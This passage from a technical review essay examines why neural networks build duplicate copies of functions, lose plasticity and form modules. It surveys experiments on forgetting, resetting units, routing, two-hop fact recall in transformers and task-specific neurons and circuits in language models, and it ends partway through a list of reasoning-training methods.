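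They also found that forgetting decreased as pretraining continued from 50,000 to 250,000 steps, which seems to conflict with Springer and colleagues' results. The two studies used different kinds of models and data, and the image classifiers may never have reached the point where longer training does harm.

The evidence is mixed on whether size alone reduces forgetting. *Wide Neural Networks Forget Less Catastrophically* (2022) reports that width has a surprisingly large effect on forgetting. *The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025) describes earlier results in which longer training removed the benefit of size, and concludes that the effect of size depends on how much a network's features change during training. *RL's Razor* (2025) reports no benefit from size in language models with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights trained on worked answers to science questions. The larger models started with better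 general abilities, but none of the three reached high accuracy on the new task without losing a substantial part of those abilities.

### Networks that stop learning

Forgetting damages old skills, but long training can also reduce plasticity, a network's ability to learn new ones. Lyle, Rowland and Dabney (2022), in *Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning*, call this capacity loss. They define capacity as how well a network can fit new answers from its current weights in a fixed amount of training, so a network can lose capacity even if it still has room to store more.

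In one experiment, researchers labelled 1,000 images of handwritten digits with the outputs of a random network and trained a second network on those labels for a fixed time. They then replaced the labels with the outputs of a new random network and continued training, repeating this for 30 rounds. The error at the end of each round rose over time, most in small networks. But very large networks, with about a million weights for the 1,000 images, got better at learning new labels.

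Lyle and colleagues then tested agents that had learned to play Atari video games. They took checkpoints from different stages of training and trained each for 50,000 steps on random targets. In most games, the later checkpoints were modestly worse at fitting these targets. In games with rare rewards, some agents' activity also collapsed into very few dimensions. One agent made no progress on a version of Pong until it had recovered from such a collapse.

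The most extensive demonstration comes from Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*. They used 1,000 classes of ImageNet photographs to train a network to tell two classes apart, then another two, and so on for thousands of tasks. Each task had 200 test images and 1,200 training images, which the network went through 250 times. The tasks didn't get harder on average, so a fall in accuracy meant the network was learning less well.

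Accuracy reached up to 88% on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, it was close to or below that of a linear network, which can't learn features of its own. The 2023 preprint, *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, reports a drop from 89% to 77%. Accuracy fell similarly across many architectures and training settings.

In another experiment, Dohare and colleagues trained a deeper network on five classes from CIFAR-100, then added five at a time until it had all 100, while continuing to train it on the old ones. After each addition, they compared it with a network trained from scratch on the same classes. Earlier training helped at first, but after 40 classes it began to do harm, and by the end the network was 5% less accurate than the one trained from scratch. Many of its units had become almost completely inactive. Its activity also occupied fewer dimensions, so by that measure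 the network had become simpler as it lost plasticity.

Gradient descent may be unable to build a fresh module from inactive units. These networks use ReLU units, which output their total if it is positive and zero otherwise. If a unit's total is well below zero for every input, slightly changing its incoming weights doesn't change the output. Changing its outgoing weights has no effect either, because they multiply zero. Neither set of weights receives a gradient, so the unit stays idle however useful it might be. The 70 idle units beside the adder could all be in this state, in which case multiplication would have to use the adder's 30 units.

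Dohare and colleagues' remedy, called continual backpropagation, regularly resets a few little-used units. It gives each hidden unit a utility score u and updates it at every step:

u ← 0.99u + 0.01 |h| Σ_k |w_k|,

where h is the unit's activation and the w_k are its outgoing weights. It resets the units with the lowest scores by giving them random incoming weights and setting their outgoing weights to zero. The reset unit has no immediate effect on the output, but its outgoing weights can now receive a gradient. New units are safe from another reset for a set number of steps. In the CIFAR-100 experiment, the method replaced about one unit every 200 steps in a layer of 512, and this was enough to eliminate the loss of plasticity.

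The success of resetting suggests that the networks lacked usable fresh units. But a penalty on large weights also preserved plasticity over at least 5,000 ImageNet tasks, so a shortage of working units may not fully explain lost plasticity. Other researchers have attributed it to the curvature of the loss. *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) presents evidence that deep linear networks don't lose plasticity, and proposes that too much nonlinearity is the cause.

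Resetting can also damage old skills. Jučas's bachelor's thesis, *Evaluating Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks Trained with Continual Backpropagation* (2025), found that the method caused more forgetting than ordinary training and three other methods. The utility score helps explain why. After 100 steps, a unit's earlier activity adds only about 37% as much to its score as it did at first, so a unit that matters only to a task not currently being trained soon looks unused.

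### Lost plasticity in language models

Most of this work used image classifiers or game-playing agents. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained language models with 5 to 314 million weights, not counting those that represent individual tokens. The models trained on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each, then repeated the cycle with new text. After each cycle, the researchers trained a copy of the model on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese, recorded how quickly it learned, and discarded the copy.

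The two smallest models became slower to learn Vietnamese after the first cycle, while the model with 83 million weights didn't begin to decline until after the seventh. Larger models also benefited more from the other languages at first. The largest improved on its first score by more than 1.5% before it began to decline.

Larger models lost plasticity later, but the delay grew less than proportionally with model size, so Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues expect that adding weights will postpone the loss without preventing it. That prediction is uncertain for commercial models, which are far larger than any they tested. They also saw plasticity loss when the mix of languages stayed constant, so it doesn't require sudden changes of task. They found growing weights and inactive units, among other changes, but could not identify a single cause.

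Resetting an entire language model is usually a poor remedy for lost plasticity. *FIRE* (2026) compares several ways to continue pretraining on new text. A model that kept its old weights learned less well the longer it had first been trained, but it still did at least as well as one that started over. A partial reset worked better. So even a model that has lost plasticity seems to contain much worth reusing.

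### Fractured and entangled representations

A network can also be hard to extend because of how it represents information. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) argues that ordinary training tends to produce fractured and entangled representations. A representation is fractured if separate parts of the network do the same job in different contexts. It is entangled if changing one feature also changes others that should be independent.

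Their main example is a pair of small networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each takes a pixel's position and outputs its colour. One came from Picbreeder, a website where people chose images they liked and an algorithm bred variations of them. The other had the same layout of units but started from random weights, and gradient descent trained it to copy the picture.

The two networks produce pictures that look identical, but their hidden units behave differently. In the Picbreeder network, left and right become symmetrical in the early layers, and later units add features such as the mouth. Changing a single weight may open the mouth or make the skull wink. In the trained network, the two sides don't match until the final layer, and changing any single weight distorts the picture in ways that make no visual sense.

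Kumar and colleagues checked whether the trained network was tidy along directions that don't line up with its units, like the tanh network that Saha and colleagues studied. They looked at the activity along its main directions and changed the weights in random directions, and the disorder remained. This makes hidden tidiness less likely, although the judgement still depends largely on how the pictures look.

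Kumar and colleagues see similar signs in language models. GPT-3, a model from 2020, correctly counted a list of pencils, pens and erasers in three out of three trials, but gave the wrong total every time for the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 no longer made this mistake. They point out that its addition could have become unified or could still consist of separate parts that now cover more cases, and its answers alone don't show which.

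Fracture and entanglement would affect a new skill differently. If a fractured network has one procedure for arithmetic in calculus and another for arithmetic in physics, training can change the first more safely, but the second won't improve with it. Only entanglement is a reason to leave the old function alone, because changing an entangled procedure might also damage something unrelated.

Kumar and colleagues argue that fractured and entangled representations make it harder to keep learning, but they don't test this by teaching either skull network a second picture. The difference between the networks may also come from the order in which they acquired their features. The ancestors of the Picbreeder skull were symmetrical long before they looked like skulls, whereas the other network was trained on the finished picture from the start.

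### Learning less or learning elsewhere

If a network has become worse at learning overall, a new skill should take longer to learn wherever it forms. If only one existing function has become hard to change, the skill can still form at a normal speed in other units, while the units that carry out the old function barely change. Ablation can show which of these happened.

The plasticity experiments measure how well a network learns, and the overtraining experiments mostly measure damage to what it already knew. Dohare and colleagues' CIFAR-100 experiment comes closest to the setting needed to test the complexity claim, because it kept the old classes in training. But it did not track which units learned the new classes, and many of the idle units were probably unusable.

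In *Modular Growth of Hierarchical Networks*, Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues trained recurrent networks to determine whether the last N digits of a binary sequence contained an odd number of ones. They made the task more complex by increasing N step by step, while requiring the networks to remain accurate on all smaller values. Networks with a fixed number of units eventually stopped progressing, but those given a new module at every step continued, with one reaching N = 200.

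Both the complexity claim and the capacity claim predict this result. A larger N requires more memory, so the fixed networks may have run out of it. Hamidi and colleagues also added each module themselves and froze the earlier ones, so training did not determine where the new task went.

None of the studies here tests whether a complicated function diverts learning to spare, working units. The two skull networks would suit a first test because they produce the same picture with very different internal organisation. An experimenter could add the same number of freshly initialised units to each and train both on a second picture, keeping the first in the training data. Freezing the added units in another pair of copies would show whether each original network could learn both pictures without training extra units. If both could, but the entangled network still relied more on its added units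 for the second picture, a lack of capacity could not explain the difference.

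## What else makes a network build a second copy of a function?

The capacity and complexity claims both assume that the old module can't easily take on anything new. But a network may also build a second copy of a function when the first copy could do the job unchanged, as happened with the scrambled digits. Something else must then prevent the network from reusing the old module for the new task. It could be where the data enters the network, how deep the old module is, what training penalises or how the inputs represent the task.

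### The same sum, learned twice

Csordás and colleagues trained networks to perform the same operation on two pairs of numbers. Each network received four two-digit numbers, a, b, c and d, and had to output the last two digits of a + b and of c + d. Each pair had its own 40 input units, and each answer had its own 20 output units. Both pairs came from the same range of numbers, so a single adder could have handled both.

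An ordinary feedforward network can't run one adder on two sums at once. To let it reuse one adder, the researchers gave it one pair of numbers at a time and set the other pair's inputs to zero. They then used masks to find the weights that each sum needed. These weights were largely separate, so the network had still learned addition twice. Removing the first sum's weights cut accuracy on that sum from 100% to 20%, but accuracy on the second sum only fell to 94%. Removing the second sum's weights cut accuracy to 21% on the second sum and 92% on the first.

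LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, separated the sums even more cleanly. Without the first sum's weights, an LSTM scored 2% on that sum and 100% on the other. It had several time steps, so it could have used the same adder on each pair in turn. But it built two adders, even when the researchers forced it to process one pair at a time.

The two sums were equally hard, and an adder that could handle the first could also handle the second without anything more. So the adder for the first sum wasn't too full or too complicated to handle both. However, the network learned both sums together from the start, so neither adder came first. The scrambled digits are closer to the case of learning a new task after an old one.

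In the addition and multiplication experiment, both operations used the same input and output units. The network had 42 input units (40 for the digits and two to indicate the operation) and 20 output units. The two operations shared more weights in the first and last layers than in the hidden layers, where they were partly separate. A low intersection over union doesn't rule out reuse here, because multiplication used 3.8 times as many weights as addition, and the score would be low even if it reused all of addition's weights.

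When masking left a feedforward network with only the weights for one operation, the network tended to perform that operation regardless of which one the input specified. An LSTM tended to produce invalid answers instead, so its two operations were probably more intertwined than the feedforward network's.

Csordás and colleagues conclude from the two experiments that sharing depends more on where the inputs and outputs are than on how similar the operations are. Lee and colleagues varied a different kind of similarity. Their two teachers always received the same inputs, so an existing unit was already connected to everything the new task needed.

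### Why an existing module can be hard to reach

Location matters because the first layer applies different weights to each pair of numbers. Suppose it computes Wx for the first pair and Vx for the second, where x is the pair's two numbers, and later layers turn Wx into a sum. Without changes, those later layers can add the second pair only if Vx is close to Wx for the same x. But V and W start as unrelated random matrices, and the loss doesn't reward making them match. Training can reduce the error just as well by changing the later weights to suit the patterns V produces.

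Csordás and colleagues propose that this is a general problem of routing, which means getting data to the module that can process it. An ordinary network has to use its weights both to move data and to transform it. The weights need a special structure to deliver data to an old module in the right form, and the researchers suspect that this structure is hard to learn. They did not separately test this possible explanation for their results.

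Networks trained on SCAN, a task of translating commands such as "jump twice" into actions, showed a related problem. Csordás and colleagues first trained networks on all kinds of commands. They then trained a mask to select the weights needed for a restricted set, in which "jump" appeared only by itself but other verbs appeared in combinations. With the mask applied, accuracy on the missing combinations fell sharply. The mask would have kept a single module for "twice" that worked with every verb, and "jump twice" would still have worked. In the LSTM, the mask had removed almost half of the output layer's weights for the jump action. The network had apparently learned separate weights for "jump" in combinations, even though the same rule covered all the verbs.

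If routing is the obstacle, networks that can learn it easily should reuse modules more. The model in *Flexible task abstractions emerge in linear networks with fast and bounded units* offers a partial test. Its output is

y = Σ_p c_p W_p x,

where each W_p is a module and c_p is a gate that controls how much the module contributes. Gradient descent trains both, but the gates change faster than the weights and can't easily become negative or grow without limit.

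The researchers trained a network with two modules on two tasks in alternating blocks, with no input indicating which task was active. In the early blocks, both modules changed to fit the current task and overwrote what they had learned about the other one. After several blocks, each module matched one task, and the network switched between tasks by changing its gates.

In the simplified equations for this process, a module's weights change at a rate proportional to c_p(y* − y), where c_p is the value of the module's gate, y* is the right answer and y is the network's output. A nearly closed gate therefore keeps training on the other task from changing its module much. A gate changes in proportion to how well its module's output lines up with the remaining error, so the gate opens quickly for a module that already fits the task. These two effects strengthen each other. Without the faster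 gates and the limits on them, the network kept relearning both tasks.

After training on three tasks, A, B and C, the network with fast gates learned the combinations A + B, A + C and B + C much faster than the network without them. So gradient descent can learn to reuse old modules when a few gates are enough to select the right ones.

But this tests only half of the routing explanation. Every module in the model reads the same input x and contributes to the same output y, so the gates never have to move data to a module. If the second pair of numbers arrived at inputs that the adder didn't read, opening the adder's gate wouldn't let it add them. A closer test would repeat the double-addition experiment with a learned switch that could send either pair to the same first layer. If the network still built two adders, routing would not be the main obstacle.

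### Facts stored at two depths

Transformers, the networks behind most language models, avoid part of this problem. Each layer of a transformer applies the same weights at every position in a text, so one module can process numbers or names wherever they appear. But different layers have different weights, and within a single pass, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. An early module can't process a late layer's result in that pass, so a function that the network needs twice in a row may have to exist at two depths.

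Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Hopping Too Late* using questions that require two facts, such as who is married to the performer of "Imagine". A model that works through the question must first identify John Lennon and then look up his wife, Yoko Ono. The researchers tested six language models with between 6.9 and 70 billion weights. To find where each name became available, they inserted activations from each layer into a separate prompt that led the model to describe what those activations represented. In a 40-layer model, Lennon's name first appeared at about layer 8 on average and Ono's at about layer 17.

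They also collected questions that a model got wrong even though it could supply both facts separately. In a procedure they call back-patching, they took an activation from a later layer, inserted it into an earlier one and ran the rest of the model again. This gave the right answer in 32% to 66% of the failed cases, depending on the model and the position patched. The early layers evidently held information that the later layers lacked or couldn't use.

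These percentages are generous because a case counted as a success if any choice of source and target layer produced the right answer, and a 40-layer model has 780 possible pairs. Some patches could have worked by luck, and an extra run through several layers might help for reasons unrelated to missing facts.

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, had more control because they trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on invented facts, with 20 facts for each of 2,000 entities. They trained it on all of these facts individually, but on two-step facts built from only 95% of them.

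The model fitted its training data after about 14,000 steps, but at that point it could answer at most 9% of new two-step questions built from the 95%. Training for roughly 50 times as long raised this to nearly 100%, a delayed improvement called grokking. The model never learned to combine the remaining 5%, even after 2 million steps.

To see how the model combined facts, Wang and colleagues replaced activations at different layers and checked whether its answer changed. The lower layers looked up the first fact and produced the intermediate entity by layer 5. The upper layers then used that entity to look up the second fact. This requires a second copy of the facts in the upper layers, but training rewarded storing a fact there only if it had served as a second step. The 5% never had, which explains why the model couldn't use them as second steps.

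The second copy took less space than memorising every combination would have. In the setting that Wang and colleagues analysed, training contained nine two-step facts for each one-step fact. A model that memorised everything would have to store ten items per one-step fact, while a model with two copies would store at most two. Raising the penalty on large weights made the model generalise sooner, as we would expect if the penalty favoured the solution that stores less. A shortage of capacity could therefore make this kind of duplication more likely.

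In *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, Johnston, Sanz and Belrose (2025) looked for the second copy by measuring how much information models could store. Earlier work had found that a well-trained transformer holds about 2 bits of facts per weight. Suppose a dataset describes 10,000 people, each with 17 relations to other people chosen at random. Identifying one person takes log₂ 10,000, or 13.3 bits, so the relations alone contain about 2.3 million bits. At 2 bits per weight, storing each relation once would take about 1.1 million weights, and storing it twice about 2.3 million. Memorising every two-step answer separately would take about 19 million weights.

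For models with 250,000 to 15 million weights trained on datasets of this kind, the assumption that each fact is stored twice fitted the results far better than the alternatives. When the models wrote out the intermediate answer, the results suggested one copy instead. This fits the depth explanation, because the written answer goes back in at the first layer, so the original copy can process it.

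The measurements depend on the figure of 2 bits per weight, though, and the models reached only about 1.6 bits on single facts in the main experiments. Johnston and colleagues also searched the models' activations for the intermediate answers and couldn't find them. Some very small models got stuck memorising two-step answers one by one, even though combining facts would have worked better. So a network doesn't always build a second copy when doing so would save space.

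Storing facts at the right depth isn't enough to make a model combine them. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, a 2024 paper, fine-tuned only selected layers of a model so that the first fact was stored in an earlier layer than the second, but the model still failed to combine invented facts. If layer order were the only obstacle, accuracy should have been about 50% even without this step, because facts stored at random depths would be in the right order half the time.

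The model may still have lacked routing. The result of the first lookup also has to arrive in a form that the second can use, and *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) attributes the difficulty in standard transformers to a mismatch of this kind between independent layers. It also reports that grokking doesn't guarantee the kind of circuit that Wang and colleagues found, so a model that generalises late may be combining facts in some other way.

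Looped transformers test the depth explanation more directly. They pass information through the same layers repeatedly, so the early layers can use what the late layers produced on the previous pass. Wang and colleagues tried a simple version in which the last four layers had the same weights as the first four. That model learned, although slowly, to combine facts that had appeared only on their own in training. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026) reports the same contrast between looped and standard transformers, and finds that extra passes let the model combine longer chains of facts, but too many make its answers worse.

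Looping doesn't solve the whole problem. *DiscoLoop* (2026) trained a two-pass transformer on two separate sets of 5,000 facts, but gave it two-step questions from only one set. The model learned to combine facts, but its accuracy was far from perfect, especially on the set it had never practised combining. Looping also didn't reach perfect accuracy in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026), whereas earlier work cited there reached almost 100% by training models to write out the intermediate step. A loop lets the network reuse the original copy, but the network still has to learn to give that copy input in a form it can use.

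### Penalties, noise and wiring

Training pressures such as a sparsity penalty can also favour separate modules. Shi and colleagues used this penalty to make the later layers of their arithmetic networks more specialised. The separation developed gradually. With a penalty of strength 5, the median specialisation score in the deepest set of hidden weights was 0.516 after 1,000 passes through the data and reached 0.883 only after 5,000. Shi and colleagues also found subnetworks for particular tasks in a small transformer and in networks trained on logic rules or images of digits.

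The form of the penalty matters because some penalties discourage mixing signals more than others. Suppose an output can get a signal through one weight of 1 or through two weights of 0.71, each from a unit that mixes the signal with another one. The squared weights add up to 1 in both cases, so a penalty on squares is the same either way. The absolute values add up to 1 in the first case and 1.41 in the second, so a penalty on absolute values favours keeping the signals apart. This fits Shi and colleagues' finding that penalising squares produced less specialisation.

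Noise can have a similar effect. In *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025) trained a network with three hidden layers of 32 units on four unrelated functions, each with its own input and output. They added noise to the hidden units, with a variance proportional to |h|^α, where h is a unit's activation. When α was 0, so that every unit received the same amount of noise, the network mixed the four functions. When α was 1 or 2, so that more active units were noisier, its connections formed four clusters.

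For one hidden layer, they calculated how much the noise adds to the squared error:

ΔL = σ² Σ_kj W_kj² |h_j|^α,

where W_kj is the weight from hidden unit j to output k and σ sets the strength of the noise. If α is 0, this is just a penalty on squared weights. Larger values of α also penalise activity, and adding a similar term to the loss produced modules without any actual noise. The effect required nonlinear units and plenty of training data. Stronger noise made the network more modular but less accurate.

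Duplicating one function is different from keeping four different functions apart, and the two pressures affect duplication differently. Suppose one unit with an activation of 1 supplies an output through a weight of 1, so the noise adds σ² to the error. If two identical units each supply half the output, the formula gives 2 × (½)²σ², or σ²/2. The noise in the two units partly cancels, so a second copy helps even if the first works perfectly. A sparsity penalty discourages the copy because the second unit needs its own incoming weights, while the two outgoing weights still add up to 1. The penalty would favour a copy only if connecting the new task to the old module took more weight than building another one.

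Shi and colleagues' network had to square both a and b in the same pass, so it needed two squarers with or without a sparsity penalty. Its two squarers therefore aren't evidence that the penalty can produce copies. Csordás and colleagues avoided this problem by giving their feedforward network one pair of numbers at a time.

The idea of penalising connections predates these experiments. Shi and colleagues cite a 2013 evolutionary study by Clune and colleagues as evidence that penalising connections during selection can promote modular networks. In *Growing Brains*, Liu, Khona and colleagues (2023) applied a related idea to gradient descent, placing the 400 hidden units of a recurrent network on a grid and penalising long connections more than short ones as it trained on 20 short tasks. Units with similar functions ended up close together. A penalty on absolute weights that ignored distance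 did not produce this arrangement.

Connection costs don't seem to be enough by themselves to produce modules. Liu and colleagues also had to let units swap places during training so that the network wouldn't get stuck with long connections. Béna and Goodman note that the two spatial studies they reviewed also needed an additional technique before modules appeared.

Distance could also encourage duplication, because two distant parts of a network might need long connections to share a module, and a second copy nearby could require less wiring. This would be a physical version of the routing problem. *Growing Brains* measured where groups of similar units formed, but not whether any two groups performed the same function.

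### How the inputs represent the task

How the inputs are arranged can determine whether a network forms modules. In *Modular representations emerge in neural networks trained to perform context-dependent tasks*, Johnston and Fusi (2024) studied tasks where the right decision depends on the context. For example, a shopper might want ripe fruit to eat today but unripe fruit for later in the week.

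Let r be 1 for ripe fruit and −1 for unripe fruit, and let c be 1 for today and −1 for later. The shopper should take the fruit when r and c match. No weighted sum of r and c can make this decision, but two ReLU units can:

h₁ = max(0, r + c) and h₂ = max(0, −r − c).

The first unit responds only to ripe fruit for today, and the second only to unripe fruit for later. Their sum is 2 for fruit the shopper should take and 0 for everything else. Each unit is active in only one context, so the network has a separate module for each context.

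If the input already has a separate unit for every combination, such as "ripe and today", a weighted sum of these units can give the decision directly, so the network doesn't need to form a module for each context.

Johnston and Fusi compared these kinds of input in networks with three variables that mattered to the decision, two contexts, and four irrelevant variables. When each variable had its own dimension in the input, training produced separate groups of units for the two contexts. When the inputs mixed the variables into many combinations, the networks either had no clear modules or used separate directions in the activity of the same units, depending on how many tasks they learned. Their 2026 paper, *When and why modular representations emerge*, describes context-dependent decisions as one example of a wider class of complex behaviour that produces modules when the input has few dimensions.

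The range of the inputs may matter too. *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (2024) argues that range, rather than statistical independence, determines when activity separates into modules.

Separate modules helped Johnston and Fusi's networks learn new contexts that were related to the old ones, while unstructured activity helped with unrelated contexts. But the networks had to make different decisions in different contexts, so their modules weren't copies of each other. The experiment doesn't show whether, if both contexts required the same calculation, each group of units would learn its own version or the network would do the calculation once before the groups diverged.

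### When the first copy is simple and has room

When the first copy of a function is neither full nor complicated, the best-supported causes of a second are depth and the location of inputs. Depth imposes the stricter limit. A standard transformer that has to calculate (2 + 6) + 3 in one pass can't send the 8 back to the layers that produced it, so it needs a second adder in a later layer unless it learns another method for the whole sum. Inputs in separate places can make building another adder easier than learning to reach the first, but they don't force the network to build one. A network that needs two results from the function at the same time also needs two copies, however simple the function is.

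The evidence for the other causes is weaker. Noise can make a second copy useful, but the experiment with noise involved four different functions. Sparsity penalties and low-dimensional inputs can keep different functions apart, but neither has been shown to make a network duplicate a function it could reuse.

Depth also complicates the earlier test for a full module, in which the experimenter freezes the idle units and trains only the old ones. An adder in the lower layers would fail this test on (2 + 6) + 3 and so appear full. To check, the experimenter could feed the 8 back into the adder's usual inputs along with the 3. If the adder then gives the right answer without further training, it had both the capacity and the skill, but the network had no way to use it a second time.

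## What do language models do when they learn a new skill?

Language models learn thousands of skills from one stream of text, and nobody assigns those skills to particular parts of the network. Most of the evidence comes from finished models, where researchers can see which skills share parts but not how the arrangement came about. Fewer studies compare a model before and after it learns something.

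### Separate neurons for separate kinds of task

In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) looked for the neurons that six models, with 24 to 123 billion weights, use for 46 tasks. The tasks cover language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and computer code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. Neuroscientists associate each of these four domains with a different network of brain regions, and the researchers wanted to know whether language models are divided in the same way.

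In each layer of a transformer, attention heads move information between positions in the text, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) then processes each position separately. The neurons in this study are the hidden units of the MLPs. For every task, the researchers collected pairs of problems that differ slightly but have different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. They used attribution patching to estimate how much each neuron contributed to the right answer, and kept the top 0.1%, or 1,311 to 2,523 neurons depending on the model.

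Two tasks from the same domain shared roughly 23% of their neurons (an average IoU of 12.9%), so even related tasks had mostly different neurons. Tasks from different domains shared roughly 6% (an average IoU of 3.0%), which is still far more than chance would produce, since random sets of the same size would have an IoU of about 0.05%.

To test whether these neurons mattered, the researchers ran a model on one task while setting the top neurons for another task to the values they would have had on the altered version of the problem. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when both tasks came from the same domain and 2.5 points when they came from different domains.

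| Domain of the neurons | Accuracy lost on other tasks in that domain | Accuracy lost on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Language | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

Language and the other domains show a clear double dissociation, because interfering with the other domains' neurons also lowered scores on the language tasks by only 0.4 points. The difference for social reasoning was not statistically significant. Only language neurons had a substantial presence in the early layers. This would make sense if the model first processes the meaning of a sentence and later neurons then use the result for reasoning.

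Shared vocabulary could account for some of the grouping, since physical problems mention objects and social problems mention people. To check this, Han and colleagues grouped the tasks by how similar their wording was. The best of these groupings scored 0.39 for agreement with the four domains, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, while the grouping by neurons scored 0.78. However, seven of the nine physical tasks used the same prompt template, with two worked examples before the question. This common format could raise their overlap even if the reasoning differed.

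### What a count of neurons can miss

The damage depends heavily on how the experimenter disables the neurons. In one of the six models, Qwen2.5-32B, Han and colleagues also replaced each neuron's activation with its average over a large sample of text. Accuracy within formal reasoning then fell by 8.0 points, compared with 32.9 when they used values from the altered problem. Within physical reasoning it fell by 1.8 points, compared with 14.9. Values from the altered problem push the model towards a wrong answer, whereas average values only remove information. The model therefore keeps most of its accuracy without these neurons, probably because others carry some of the same information. The losses within each domain were still larger than the losses across domains.

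The degree of overlap also depends on the cut-off for selecting neurons. Overlap within domains was 5.4 times the overlap across domains for the top 0.05% of neurons, but only 1.4 times for the top 5%. A few highly specialised neurons seem to work alongside a much larger group that contributes a little to many kinds of task.

The analysis also leaves out attention heads, and it measures neurons only at the last position before the answer. If two tasks share a step that the model carries out earlier in the text, their overlap scores could leave it out. The scores could also overstate how much two skills share, because skills can use the same neurons but separate directions in their activity, as Saha and colleagues found in tanh networks.

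For comparison, Han and colleagues analysed the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 124 million weights. It answered both versions of a language problem correctly 77% of the time. In the three reasoning domains it did so at most 9% of the time, below the 25% expected from guessing. Overlap within domains was still 2.67 times overlap across them. Without the language tasks, the ratio fell to 1.57, and the difference was only borderline significant.

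They conclude that the separation depends on a model being able to solve the tasks and isn't an artefact of how they wrote the problems. This seems right, but the comparison is little evidence about capacity. Attribution can't locate a skill that a model doesn't have, so GPT-2's scores don't show how a small model would arrange the same skills if it could learn them.

Han and colleagues suggest that interference explains the separation. If neurons for different kinds of reasoning were mixed together, their signals might interfere with each other when a text requires several kinds at once, and training on one kind would disturb the others. Both effects could occur even if the old function isn't unusually complicated and the group of neurons has spare capacity. They didn't test this explanation, which would require tracking the neurons during training.

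### Circuits that several tasks share

Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, compared whole circuits, including attention heads and the connections between parts. They studied five models with 2 to 8 billion weights. For each task, they added connections in order of estimated importance until the circuit kept at least 85% of the model's performance. On average, these circuits contained 0.7% to 3% of the connections.

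Half of the ten main tasks concerned the form of language, such as matching a verb to its subject. The others required what the researchers call functional abilities, such as keeping track of which object is in which box. The median overlap (IoU) between circuits was 0.15 for two formal tasks, 0.11 for two functional tasks and 0.11 for one of each. If the models had one region for linguistic form, circuits for the formal tasks should overlap a great deal with each other and very little with the rest.

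A clearer division appeared when the researchers ran each circuit on other tasks. On a scale where 1 matches the full model and 0 means no contribution, the median score was 0.11 for a formal circuit on another formal task and 0.14 for a functional circuit on another functional task. For circuits run on tasks from the other group, the medians were 0.01 and 0.05. All of these scores are low, so most circuits contributed little to other tasks. The groups separated more clearly when the researchers built circuits from whole components or from individual neurons.

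The circuits for reasoning generally didn't contain the circuits for grammar, even though all of these tasks arrive as text. But every circuit included every MLP in the model, and most of the connections that all the tasks shared ran from one MLP to another. Excluding these connections cut the circuits to half their size or less, but only lowered the median IoU from 0.11 to 0.10.

This may help explain why Han and colleagues found a stronger division. An MLP contains thousands of neurons, so two tasks can use the same MLP but different neurons within it. The tasks in the functional group also varied widely, from recalling capital cities to picking a later year.

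Some pairs of tasks shared much more. Naming a country's capital and naming the country a capital belongs to had an IoU of 0.43. The average was 0.27 among three tasks that involve keeping track of people or objects: working out who receives a gift, recalling an object's colour and recalling what is in a box. Merullo and colleagues had already found in 2024 that the circuits for the gift and colour tasks in GPT-2 medium use many of the same mechanisms. Sharing seems to depend on the steps a task requires, as it did in the recurrent networks where one cluster of units served several tasks with a delayed response.

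In the Llama-3 model with 8 billion weights, the circuit for simple addition, subtraction and multiplication did not overlap especially much with the circuit for choosing a year later than a given one, although both tasks require comparing or combining numbers.

In *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, Sun (2025) found a similar lack of unity within addition. Sun tested Gemma-2-2B, a model with 2 billion weights, on sums of two numbers, each one to eight digits long. That makes 64 types of problem, such as a three-digit number plus an eight-digit one. For each type, Sun ranked the model's roughly 79,000 connections by importance, then measured how closely the rankings agreed.

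When Sun linked any two types whose rankings had a correlation of at least 0.4, all 64 joined into one group. At a threshold of 0.6, they split into about five groups, largely according to which number had more digits. The model also tended to be more accurate when the longer number came first, sometimes by more than 20 percentage points. A single procedure that ignored the order of the numbers would be equally accurate either way.

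This suggests that the hypothetical 30-unit adder is too simple a picture of a language model. Gemma seems to have overlapping sets of components for different kinds of sum, so there may be no single adder for a new operation to extend. Learning another operation might strengthen some of these components, leave others unchanged and bring a few more into use.

### Strengthening what is already there

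To see how training produced the circuits a model uses for different tasks, researchers have to compare its circuits before and after training on a particular skill. Finding that the tasks use different circuits doesn't show how those circuits formed.

Prakash and colleagues did this in 2024 for tracking objects in boxes, using Llama-7B. Han and colleagues cite the result as evidence that instruction-tuned models largely keep the circuit structure of their base models, which have only been through pretraining. Hanna and colleagues cite it as evidence that fine-tuning mostly enhances existing circuits. But a circuit has to exist before training can enhance it, so the result mainly concerns skills that a model already has to some degree.

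Multi-step mathematical reasoning is a harder test because training can greatly improve it. The base model Qwen2.5-32B solves about 61% of the problems in MATH500, a set of competition questions, while versions trained to reason at length solve more than 95%.

### Attention heads that join the circuit

Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, searched for new attention heads in models trained to reason. They found the circuits of a base model and a trained one and called a head emergent if it appeared only in the trained model's circuit. They compared three kinds of training:

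- **Distillation:** a small model learns to imitate the worked solutions of a stronger model.
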